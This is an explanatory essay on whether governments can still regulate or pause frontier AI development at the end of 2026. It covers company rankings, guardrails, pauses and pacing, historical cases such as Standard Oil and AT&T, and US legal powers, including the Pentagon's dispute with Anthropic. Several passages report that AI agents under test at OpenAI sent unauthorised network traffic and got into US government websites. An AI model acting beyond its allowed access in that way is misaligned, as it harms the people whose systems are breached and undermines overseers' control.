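# Whether governments can still regulate or pause frontier AI development

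## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do nearly all of that work. People have called for a halt or a slowdown since 2023. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, asked for limits on the whole industry, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A more fatalistic view is that the companies have become so capable, rich and useful that no government can bind them any longer. To judge that view, a reader needs to know who the companies are, how they make their models, and what a government would have to do to stop them or set them conditions.

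### The companies and what they build

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead frontier AI development at the end of 2026. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the major models through the same nine tests and combines the results into one index. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it placed Google's newest model third. The order changes quickly. On 27 October, an Anthropic model led with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google ahead with 59, and by 17 November Anthropic led again.

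Behind these three come Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies. How far behind they are depends on how the models are judged. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a ranking in which people vote on models' answers and the models are rated much like chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. With a 25-point gap, voters prefer the stronger model only about 54 times in 100. China's DeepSeek trailed the leader by 79 points, and by the same formula voters would still choose it almost 40 times in 100. The gaps are much wider on harder tests, as the October scores below show.

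To train a frontier model, a developer builds or rents data centres full of specialised chips. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Engineers measure this computing work, called compute, in operations. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference, and a model often gives a better answer when it has more computing time to work on a question.

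In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few (serving millions of customers takes far more). The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government trying to prevent a model from being created therefore has a few very large buildings to watch, but once a model has leaked, it would have to look almost everywhere to contain it.

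The cost of training keeps the field small. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms can build one. The sums have since grown, and in *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Advanced chips are also scarce, because a small number of factories make virtually all of them.

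Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these "open-weight" models are the main way frontier abilities reach people outside the large companies. In late October, the best model available for download scored 32 on the index, 26 points below the leader, according to Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights had not yet come out, scored 46, still well below the leader, but it took first place on one of the nine tests.

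### Guardrails, pauses and pacing

A guardrail is a binding rule that lets development continue under conditions, such as testing, reporting, audits or a regulator's power to block a release. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have been a guardrail because it let companies train any model as long as they met its requirements. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models would have had to file plans for testing and for limiting the risk of "critical harms" (mass casualties, or damage above $500 million), and to take reasonable care to avoid those harms. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so and caused such harm.

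A pause is a binding halt to training or releasing models beyond a stated limit, either for a time or until some condition is met. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works out a version in which states ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. They also move larger groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the compute limit useless, and check on one another. Although many people take "pause" to mean switching AI off, this design would let people keep using existing models, provided none is catastrophically dangerous.

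Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His later proposals, as VandeHei and Allen summarise them, include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A company can also pace itself without a law. Anthropic had recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, though this did not oblige OpenAI or Google to wait.

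These categories sometimes overlap. Amodei also wants the government to have the authority to block training or releases. A law granting that authority is a guardrail, but using it to block a company's model amounts to a pause for that company.

### What it means to dominate

People who say a few companies dominate AI may mean that those companies lead in capability, that they lead in knowledge, or that everyone else depends on them.

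A company leads in capability when it has the best models. These leads are short. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other. Cotra still worries that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to speed up its own development. Having the best model does not exempt a company from the law, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on a test of professional work in June 2026, when a government order had already taken the model offline. The listing noted that it was not available for use.

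A lead in knowledge is harder to measure from outside, because companies know what they have in training while officials mostly see what reaches the market. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. No public ranking covers those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this area. The companies' own understanding has gaps too. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, and according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Officials who rely on a company to tell them what its systems are doing may therefore miss problems that the company has not yet found.

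A government or an economy is dependent on a company when it cannot easily do without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a state that regulates firms it also relies on for its operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Political scientists use the term "structural power" for the influence a company has because others need it, even if it never lobbies. A company can have this power without any technical lead. For example, a tax office may depend on software run by a firm that trails its competitors on every test.

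### Cannot, will not, should not

Ben Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes a circle of excuses. The companies' leaders say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they could not stop even if they wanted to, because of China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion. Whether or not he is right in every case, these excuses mix different kinds of claim: that governments cannot act, that they are unwilling to act, and that acting would be a mistake.

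Much of the evidence people offer that governments cannot control frontier AI is about whether they are willing to. James Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that two weeks of events, during which OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into US government websites, had shown the technology to be "beyond the control of governments". The piece is mainly about a "morally binding" commitment that company executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September, under which no public authority receives reports or imposes sanctions. Trump's signature does not show that a stricter commitment was impossible. His statement in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, which Karen Kornbluh (2026) quotes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, is also a refusal. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven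 weeks after Amodei's September call to slow down, which several rivals had backed. The lack of new laws is as consistent with a government that cannot act as with one that does not want to.

Some objections concern whether governments should regulate or pause AI development, rather than whether they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The last two reasons bear only on desirability. The first has some bearing on feasibility, since a halt in one country may achieve little if another carries on. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's own proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated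 companies. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs and small firms could not. This is an argument against having the rules, and it assumes they would have a real effect.

Barnett isolates the question of ability by asking whether governments could restrain AI development "should they want to do so". Barnett also distinguishes situations in which restraint has become effectively impossible from those in which it remains possible but would require great economic, political or social sacrifices. Ability also depends on how quickly governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a parliament has every legal power it needs but first uses those powers two years after a dangerous model comes out, it was in practice unable to prevent that release.

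### The argument that it is too late

No single author makes the full case that it is too late for governments to regulate or pause frontier AI development. The version below combines worries that different people have raised separately.

1. A government can make a measure against frontier AI companies effective only if it has all of these:
   - legal authority to impose it;
   - knowledge of what the companies are building;
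   - physical reach over the means, above all chips, data centres and weights;
   - political will that survives pressure from the companies;
   - enough restraint from rivals, at home and abroad, that others do not simply carry on with what it has stopped.
2. The dominance of the leading companies has removed at least one of these conditions.
3. The measure is therefore out of reach.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument's form helps its defenders, who need to show only that one condition is missing and can pick the weakest. But that condition must be absent, or at least too weak for the measure being considered. For example, officials who know less about a model than they would like may still know enough to require a safety plan for it.

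Political will also fits awkwardly in the list of conditions. A government that has the law, the information and the means, but gives way to lobbying, is unwilling to act rather than unable. The difference matters in practice because political will can return after an election or an accident. Barnett classes company influence as reversible, and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

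The word "dominance" raises another problem when a measure depends on restraint from rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, and that the same holds among countries. This would be just as true if fifty small laboratories shared the frontier, so a measure may fail because of rivalry rather than any company's size or strength.

The answer may also depend on the measure. A guardrail generally requires less of a government than a pause does on each of the five conditions.

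| Condition | Guardrail (safety plans and a duty of care) | Pause (no training above a threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Power to demand documents and to sue or fine | Power to forbid the activity outright |
| Knowledge | Company filings, plus some means of checking them | Every large training run, including any that a developer hides |
| Physical reach | Little, if the company has staff and assets in the country | Control over where large numbers of chips are and what they do |
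| Political will | Enough to pass a law and enforce it | Enough to hold out while investors lose money and promised benefits wait |
| Restraint from rivals | Helpful | Essential if the halt is to last |

Asking less is no guarantee of success. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, and the bill died for want of a governor's signature.

Guardrails are not always easier to enforce than pauses. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same machinery as halting it, because in each case the state must be able to see what happens on the chips. Barnett exempts regimes that rest mainly on legal liability or on companies' reports of their own safety work, which provide much less assurance. By this reasoning, Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would be hard to enforce, even though it sounds mild. A regulator can see a public release from outside, but to enforce the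 wait it would have to know whether engineers inside the company had already started using the new model to develop its successor.

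## Whether market dominance puts companies beyond state control

The argument that it is too late to regulate or pause frontier AI development assumes that companies' dominance has already deprived governments of something they need to do so. In its most general form, the claim is that a company can become so large, and so necessary to everyone else, that no state can direct it any longer. States have confronted dominant companies before, in oil, telephones, banking and online payments, so there is some history to test the claim against.

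### Inevitable, locked in, infeasible or unlikely

People who believe governments have lost control of AI call the outcome inevitable or locked in, or they call government action infeasible or unlikely. These are different claims. An outcome is inevitable if it will happen no matter what anyone chooses. It is locked in if people once had a choice but can no longer reverse the result without unacceptable sacrifices. Government action is infeasible if the government cannot carry it out with its current means, and unlikely if it can but probably won't.

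Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Speakers who described AI as inevitable included William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings. Leach disagrees and attributes the pursuit of ever larger general-purpose models to choices by powerful people at a small number of companies.

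The theory behind the word is technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. According to the paper, determinism draws attention to hard physical limits but leaves out the institutions and interests that help to steer a technology. That objection is strongest when applied to the pace of development. Physics limits how fast a chip can run, but it does not determine how many chips a company buys or when it starts the next training run.

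An outcome may also be inevitable over decades but avoidable for the next few years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that rules restricting the training and use of AI might delay the economic effects, but finds no compelling reason to expect them to hold growth at its historical rate for several decades. Someone could accept this and still think a two-year pause is achievable.

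Freethink's *Governing AGI*, an essay on American policy, claims that the attempt to control the speed of AI development through rules on models "proved impossible". It cites the lack of agreed technical thresholds, the lack of a strong body to enforce the rules, and President Trump's later repeal of his predecessor's directives. But a legislature can set up an enforcement body, and Trump chose to repeal the directives, so neither fact shows that control is impossible. The essay's example from the 1990s is more troubling. The United States capped the strength of encryption in exported software, and because companies did not want to maintain two versions, the weak version became the standard everywhere, including at home. The rule changed what the companies did, but it made their customers less secure.

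### Bremmer's claim that companies hold a kind of sovereignty

The best-known argument that technology companies have escaped state control comes from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group. In 2021 he called the emerging world order "technopolar", meaning that a handful of technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer argues that these companies own a growing share of the infrastructure on which societies run, and write the rules in digital space, where states have limited power. Their power grows as more of economic, political and military life moves into that space. Earlier giants such as the East India Company, by contrast, had to work in physical space and through governments.

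Bremmer's main example is what technology companies did after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used. The companies acted on their own initiative, while Congress and the courts took no action. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, which Bremmer wrote in 2025, adds Elon Musk's refusal, against the Pentagon's wishes, to extend Starlink's satellite internet to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack. On AI, Bremmer argues that only a few companies have the data, compute and talent to build advanced systems, that no government can move fast enough to control them, and that any rules would be out of date before they took effect.

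In these examples, companies acted where governments did not and turned down requests, but none defied a binding order from its own government. The Pentagon pleaded with Musk rather than going to court. Still, Ukraine had no other satellite network, and legal power over a supplier is of little use to a state that cannot do without the supply.

Others have put the claim more strongly than Bremmer does. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) describes the companies as having effectively become "independent, sovereign actors" in digital realms. In World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, a critic interprets Bremmer as predicting that they will soon outgrow government control. But Bremmer's 2021 piece concedes that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are all on some state's territory, so states do have leverage. This matters more for AI than for the social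 networks Bremmer had in mind, because frontier training needs very large buildings and chips from a few factories.

Scholars of state power reply that even large technology companies remain subject to governments. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered Bremmer in an article excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021). Walt points out that companies have limited liability and legal personhood because governments granted them, and that the Chinese company Huawei lost access to chips it needed because a government blocked the sales. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, argues that companies can resist regulation but must eventually comply. They cannot complete a merger that the authorities oppose or offer a service that breaks local law. On Bradford's account, OpenAI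 is sovereign only in that it can choose to stay out of a market. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the European Union over its rules, but he withdrew the threat within days.

That freedom is of little use to a company facing a guardrail, because using it means losing the customers. It is a larger problem for a pause, because a developer whose model is banned in France can go on training the next one in Texas. Only a state with authority over the developer, or over something the developer cannot replace, can stop the training, and few states have that authority. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds no country outside the two producers, the United States and China, on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Even those two rely on foreign lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and on Taiwanese factories. For a pause, then,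 Walt's "states" are the United States, China and a few places that control a vital supply.

Bradford quotes Walt, who also asks whether Facebook or France is more likely to exist in a hundred years. France probably is, but a state can outlive a company and still fail to stop it in time.

Simon Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that states and companies hold different kinds of power. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a small number of companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. His earlier *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) identifies the problem as a mismatch between those with leverage over AI and those with an interest in governing it. Bradford similarly holds that governments have the instruments to regulate, but that it is uncertain whether they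 will use them on firms they consider essential to their economic and geopolitical interests. Most of Bremmer's case also concerns willingness rather than ability, so it fits "unlikely" better than "infeasible" as a description of state control. The exception is his point about speed, since willingness will not help if no government can act before its rules go out of date.

### The Collingridge dilemma

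David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of the worry about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge reasons that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to prevent them. People seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at the same time. Early on, they can still control the technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), by the philosopher Marvin Croy, presents the passage along with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol.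 By the time everyone could see the harm, such changes had become hard to make.

Collingridge called the second half of the problem entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the first one, so changing it means changing them too. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Audley Genus and Stirling find further obstacles in his work. Competition between firms or nations narrows the options anyone considers, and experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are also expensive to correct once they prove mistaken. AI data centres have all of those features, though their size also makes them easier to monitor.

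Collingridge describes late control as "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves many cases where it is possible. Control that is "costly and slow" can also still be possible. In the terms used above, the dilemma therefore implies a risk of lock-in, although people often cite it as proof that late control must fail.

The record since 1980 is also evidence against the fatalistic reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, covers forty years of managing environmental, health and safety risks and finds that the tension is real but did not make control impossible. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Nuclear power and civil aviation became very safe, according to the article, even though nobody could calculate their worst risks well. It helped that the risky equipment was in relatively few facilities or followed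 standard designs, that technically competent organisations ran it, and that hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

The article, which predates today's models, counts artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hard to regulate. The term covers so many activities that rules aimed at it are likely to restrict the wrong ones. Frontier training is a much narrower target. It resembles nuclear power in having few sites and skilled operators, but there is no similarly broad agreement that it needs strict control. The article also describes moratoria on early genetic engineering and, decades later, on experiments to make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible. Much of governments' control over that research came from public funding, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI.

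Where AI stands on Collingridge's timeline is open to dispute. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. That judgement dates from June, before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into US government websites. Croy criticises Collingridge, arguing that people learn about a technology's dangers gradually and that many technologies sit between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Frontier AI in late 2026 seems to be between those extremes. Officials have far more evidence than they had in 2023, and the technology is becoming entrenched but is not yet fully so.

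### The argument that the outcome is still open

The opposing argument is that AI companies depend on things states govern, that no technical law fixes the pace of development, and that keeping the option to restrain AI would do little harm compared with losing it. If so, governments can still act and have good reason to protect their ability to do so.

It is hard to deny that frontier developers depend on states. They need courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property, a grid connection, imported chips, and land to build on. Walt, Bradford and Chesterman all assert some version of this dependence, and Bremmer concedes it. But it gives a state leverage only if the state can bear the damage of using it. A government has more reason to hesitate before cutting power to a data center that also runs hospital records than to one that only trains the next model, and economic dependence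 on the companies adds more such reasons.

Von Thun and Hanley argue in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* that regulators already have much of what they need in antitrust law and in common-carrier rules, which require the owner of essential infrastructure to serve everyone on fair terms. They may well be right about protecting competition, which is their concern. But breaking up a dominant developer would not slow AI down, and it could leave a government that wanted a pause with more laboratories to monitor.

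In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, West says there is "nothing inevitable" about where the technology goes. Over almost seventy years, the term AI has covered expert systems, robotics, neural networks and now very large models. This history shows that the field can change direction, but not that governments can bring about such a change. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is more direct evidence that the pace of development is not inevitable, because it shows that managers decide when a run starts. Competition puts a company that delays alone at a disadvantage, but this is a coordination problem, so it may have remedies that a law of nature would not.

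The burden of keeping options open is the most doubtful part of the argument. Barnett holds that tracking chips, requiring reports on capabilities and keeping chip production concentrated would preserve the ability to restrain AI while imposing a relatively small burden today. Barnett would rather governments moved early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. *Technology Speed Limits* gives an economic rationale, using a model in which society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that people are impatient for. Restraint today has extra value in the model because society can still halt if bad news arrives in the meantime.

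Collingridge, who also advised keeping options open, warned that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy adds that if nobody can predict the harms, nobody can work out how much to spend on flexibility. Barnett calls the costs small without putting a figure on them. That is plausible for a register of where large numbers of chips are, which would cost little compared with the data centres that house them, but much less plausible for holding back a generation of models. A reader who thinks catastrophe very improbable will also give up less than Barnett would to keep the option open, even if the two agree on all the facts.

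The argument refutes the claim that market dominance inevitably puts companies beyond state control, and anyone who says this outcome is locked in has to prove it. It cannot show that governments will act, or act quickly enough.

### What happened when states took on dominant companies

Four episodes give both sides something to explain.

| Case | Lever | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Federal antitrust suit under the Sherman Act of 1890 | Four and a half years from suit (November 1906) to Supreme Court ruling (May 1911) | The company split into 34 |
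| AT&T | Federal antitrust suit, then a settlement | Just over nine years from suit (November 1974) to break-up (January 1984) | Seven regional companies took over local telephone service |
| US banks after 2008 | Public capital, then the Dodd-Frank Act | Four weeks from the failure of Lehman Brothers to the first capital; 22 months to the Act | The largest banks survived, with higher capital requirements and regular stress tests |
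| Ant Group and Chinese platforms | Suspension of a share sale, fines, removal from app stores | Ten days from Jack Ma's speech (24 October 2020) to the suspension; under six months to Alibaba's fine | Ant had to reorganise under financial supervision; Alibaba paid 18.2 billion yuan |

Standard Oil refined about nine-tenths of American oil at its height, and it evaded legal control for years. When Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company out of the Standard Oil trust in 1892, the owners reorganised under New Jersey's more permissive laws. Only the federal government could act against them across state lines. AI developers also have some choice of jurisdiction. By the time the federal government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, new oil fields and rivals had already cut its share to roughly two-thirds. The shareholders received stakes in all the successor companies, and John D. Rockefeller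 ended up richer. The long delay mattered less than it would in AI, because oil refining in 1911 was still recognisably the business that had worried Congress when it passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890.

AT&T is the better comparison for a company the state relies on. It employed about a million people and ran most of the American telephone system. The Defense Department considered a single network vital to national security, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the administration to drop its antitrust case against the company. The Justice Department pressed on, and AT&T settled by agreeing to be broken up. The Defense Department had also sided with AT&T in an earlier antitrust suit, filed in 1949. The 1956 settlement of that suit left the company whole, although it confined AT&T largely to regulated communications and made it license its patents. AT&T was dominant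 and claimed to be indispensable both times, so the different outcomes suggest that its dominance did not decide the matter. However, AT&T had no foreign competitor ready to overtake it during the reorganisation, whereas American AI companies can point to China.

The banks offer pessimists the most support. The US government moved very fast at first. On 13 October 2008 the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and had them accept public capital. It could do this because the banks badly needed confidence restored and supervisors already knew them from the inside. Lasting rules took much longer. Banks did not have to comply with the main part of the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading on their own account, until July 2015. Several of the largest banks came out of the crisis larger. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some institutions made it difficult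 to prosecute them, because charges might harm the economy. Structural power protected the banks in some ways, but the state still imposed capital rules and stress tests on companies it did not dare to close.

Chesterman remarks that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and the bank reforms suggest that this is often true within countries too. Waiting for a crisis was tolerable in finance because public money could repair much of the damage, but money could repair less of the damage from an AI system that had spread too widely to be recalled.

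China's treatment of Ant Group is the clearest example of a state controlling a dominant company. Ant ran Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users, and was preparing the largest share sale in history. Ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech, the stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba, and in July the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed in New York. Bremmer writes in a 2025 essay, reposted in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*, that Beijing has since reasserted total control over its technology sector.

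Chinese regulators could move that fast partly because they did not have to fear that an independent court would block them. A democracy could not copy the method without giving up protections it values. The ten days also followed sixteen years in which the authorities had let Alipay grow. Beijing later eased the pressure as growth slowed, and in February 2025 Ma was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping at his invitation.

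In all these cases, the product or service remained available. Americans went on buying kerosene and making telephone calls, banks went on lending, and Alipay went on handling payments. The episodes are good evidence that a state can restructure a dominant company or impose conditions on it, but weaker evidence about whether it can impose a pause, which has to stop the activity itself.

The comparison is least reassuring about how quickly governments can act. A lawsuit as long as AT&T's that ended in December 2026 would have begun in late 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The bank rescue and the Ant suspension were each quick enough to happen between one frontier model release and the next. Officials used existing powers in the Ant case, while Congress authorised the money for the banks ten days before the rescue, during a panic. Without a crisis that made the legislature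 act quickly, a government would depend on existing powers to act against an AI company.

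## Powers to compel or exclude an AI company under US law

Without new legislation, a US president could act against an AI company only by using laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as supplying an army, imposing sanctions and keeping spies out of government computers. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with one such law and used two others against it. Anthropic sued over both uses and has so far won one case and lost the other.

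*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the government's existing powers and concludes that they would not let it license frontier AI, though several could achieve part of what licensing would. It ranks the Defense Production Act first, and also ranks export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding highly.

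### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", and official guidance now extends the Act's main powers to cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Most of the Act is temporary. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives September 2026 as the end of the latest extension, so any later order under the temporary parts would need another extension. Congress has let the Act lapse before, in October 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War.

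Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel. Agencies routinely use it to issue priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. They obtained masks and ventilators this way during the Covid pandemic. Rozenshtein explains that a priority order for AI would give the government the same model every other customer gets, but ahead of them. It would not prohibit the company from doing anything.

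The president can also require a company to accept a contract. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers products the company does not make. Some agencies have assumed that it does, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, or up to a year in prison, a more serious threat to its executives.

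Finally, Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defense requires. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and presidents have barely used it since. *Existing Authorities* describes how the Commerce Department might use it to restrain AI, either by allotting advanced chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions or by ordering those that didn't to put other work ahead of building dangerous models. The memorandum calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

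It is unclear whether a power to compel production includes a power to forbid it. Critics of President Biden's use of the Act argued that it covers production, not restriction. *Existing Authorities* describes that objection as legally dubious. Rationing does restrict people, since copper that went to a shell factory in 1951 was not available to a carmaker. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency went further and used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting masks and gloves without its approval.

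In both cases, however, the government withheld goods from one user so that another could have them. The Act also lets the president control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. AI chips may well be scarce enough, but a pause would keep them from being used for frontier training whether or not the military needed them. Government lawyers would struggle to present that as meeting a defense requirement.

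Title VII is better suited to guardrails. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. In October 2023 Biden relied on it in an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. By the end of January 2024 the Commerce Department was requiring these reports. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before any court had struck it down. The order still carried legal risk, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and Biden wanted reports indefinitely.

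Section 708, also in Title VII, lets companies make voluntary agreements that would otherwise expose them to antitrust suits, if the president approves. It does not expire with the rest of the Act. *Existing Authorities* lists an agreement to pause or pace the growth of training runs among the section's possible uses. No company has to join such an agreement, so a single holdout could defeat it. But section 708 would let Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate the industry-wide limits their leaders want without fearing prosecution for collusion.

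### Emergency powers, communications law and federal contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 underlies most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Act then allows the president to block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it is explicitly a power to forbid.

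The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would suit an order against a foreign developer, or against an American cloud company that rents chips to one. It would be much less suited to an order against an American company training a model in Texas, because the government would have to identify both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Foreign investors or customers might provide that interest, but using it to halt domestic research would be new. The Act also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a developer would argue that it also covers published model weights.

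Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a war or national emergency, and the next clause covers wire communications in a war or under the threat of one. *Existing Authorities* lists section 606(c) among its less promising options. Data centres are not radio stations, and although the government might try to cut a data centre's outside network links, most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

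Federal contracts are a simpler way to impose conditions. The government can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, which could include safety tests or reports. These terms bind only companies that want the contract, but they can spread through an industry quickly. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts within 180 days. By late February, according to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

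### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions, the company dropped most but kept those two.

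On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes two threats from that meeting. The Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

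Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, thought the government had an arguable case for compelling supply as long as the Pentagon wanted only different contract terms. The government could argue that the weights would be the same, while Anthropic could answer that Claude without its restrictions was a product it did not sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thought an order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government was relying on a vaguer statute. Rozenshtein also observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

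Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the two designations went to different courts.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Rulings | Position in November 2026 |
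|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Rita Lin) | Temporary block, 26 March; final judgment for Anthropic, 27 August | Struck down |
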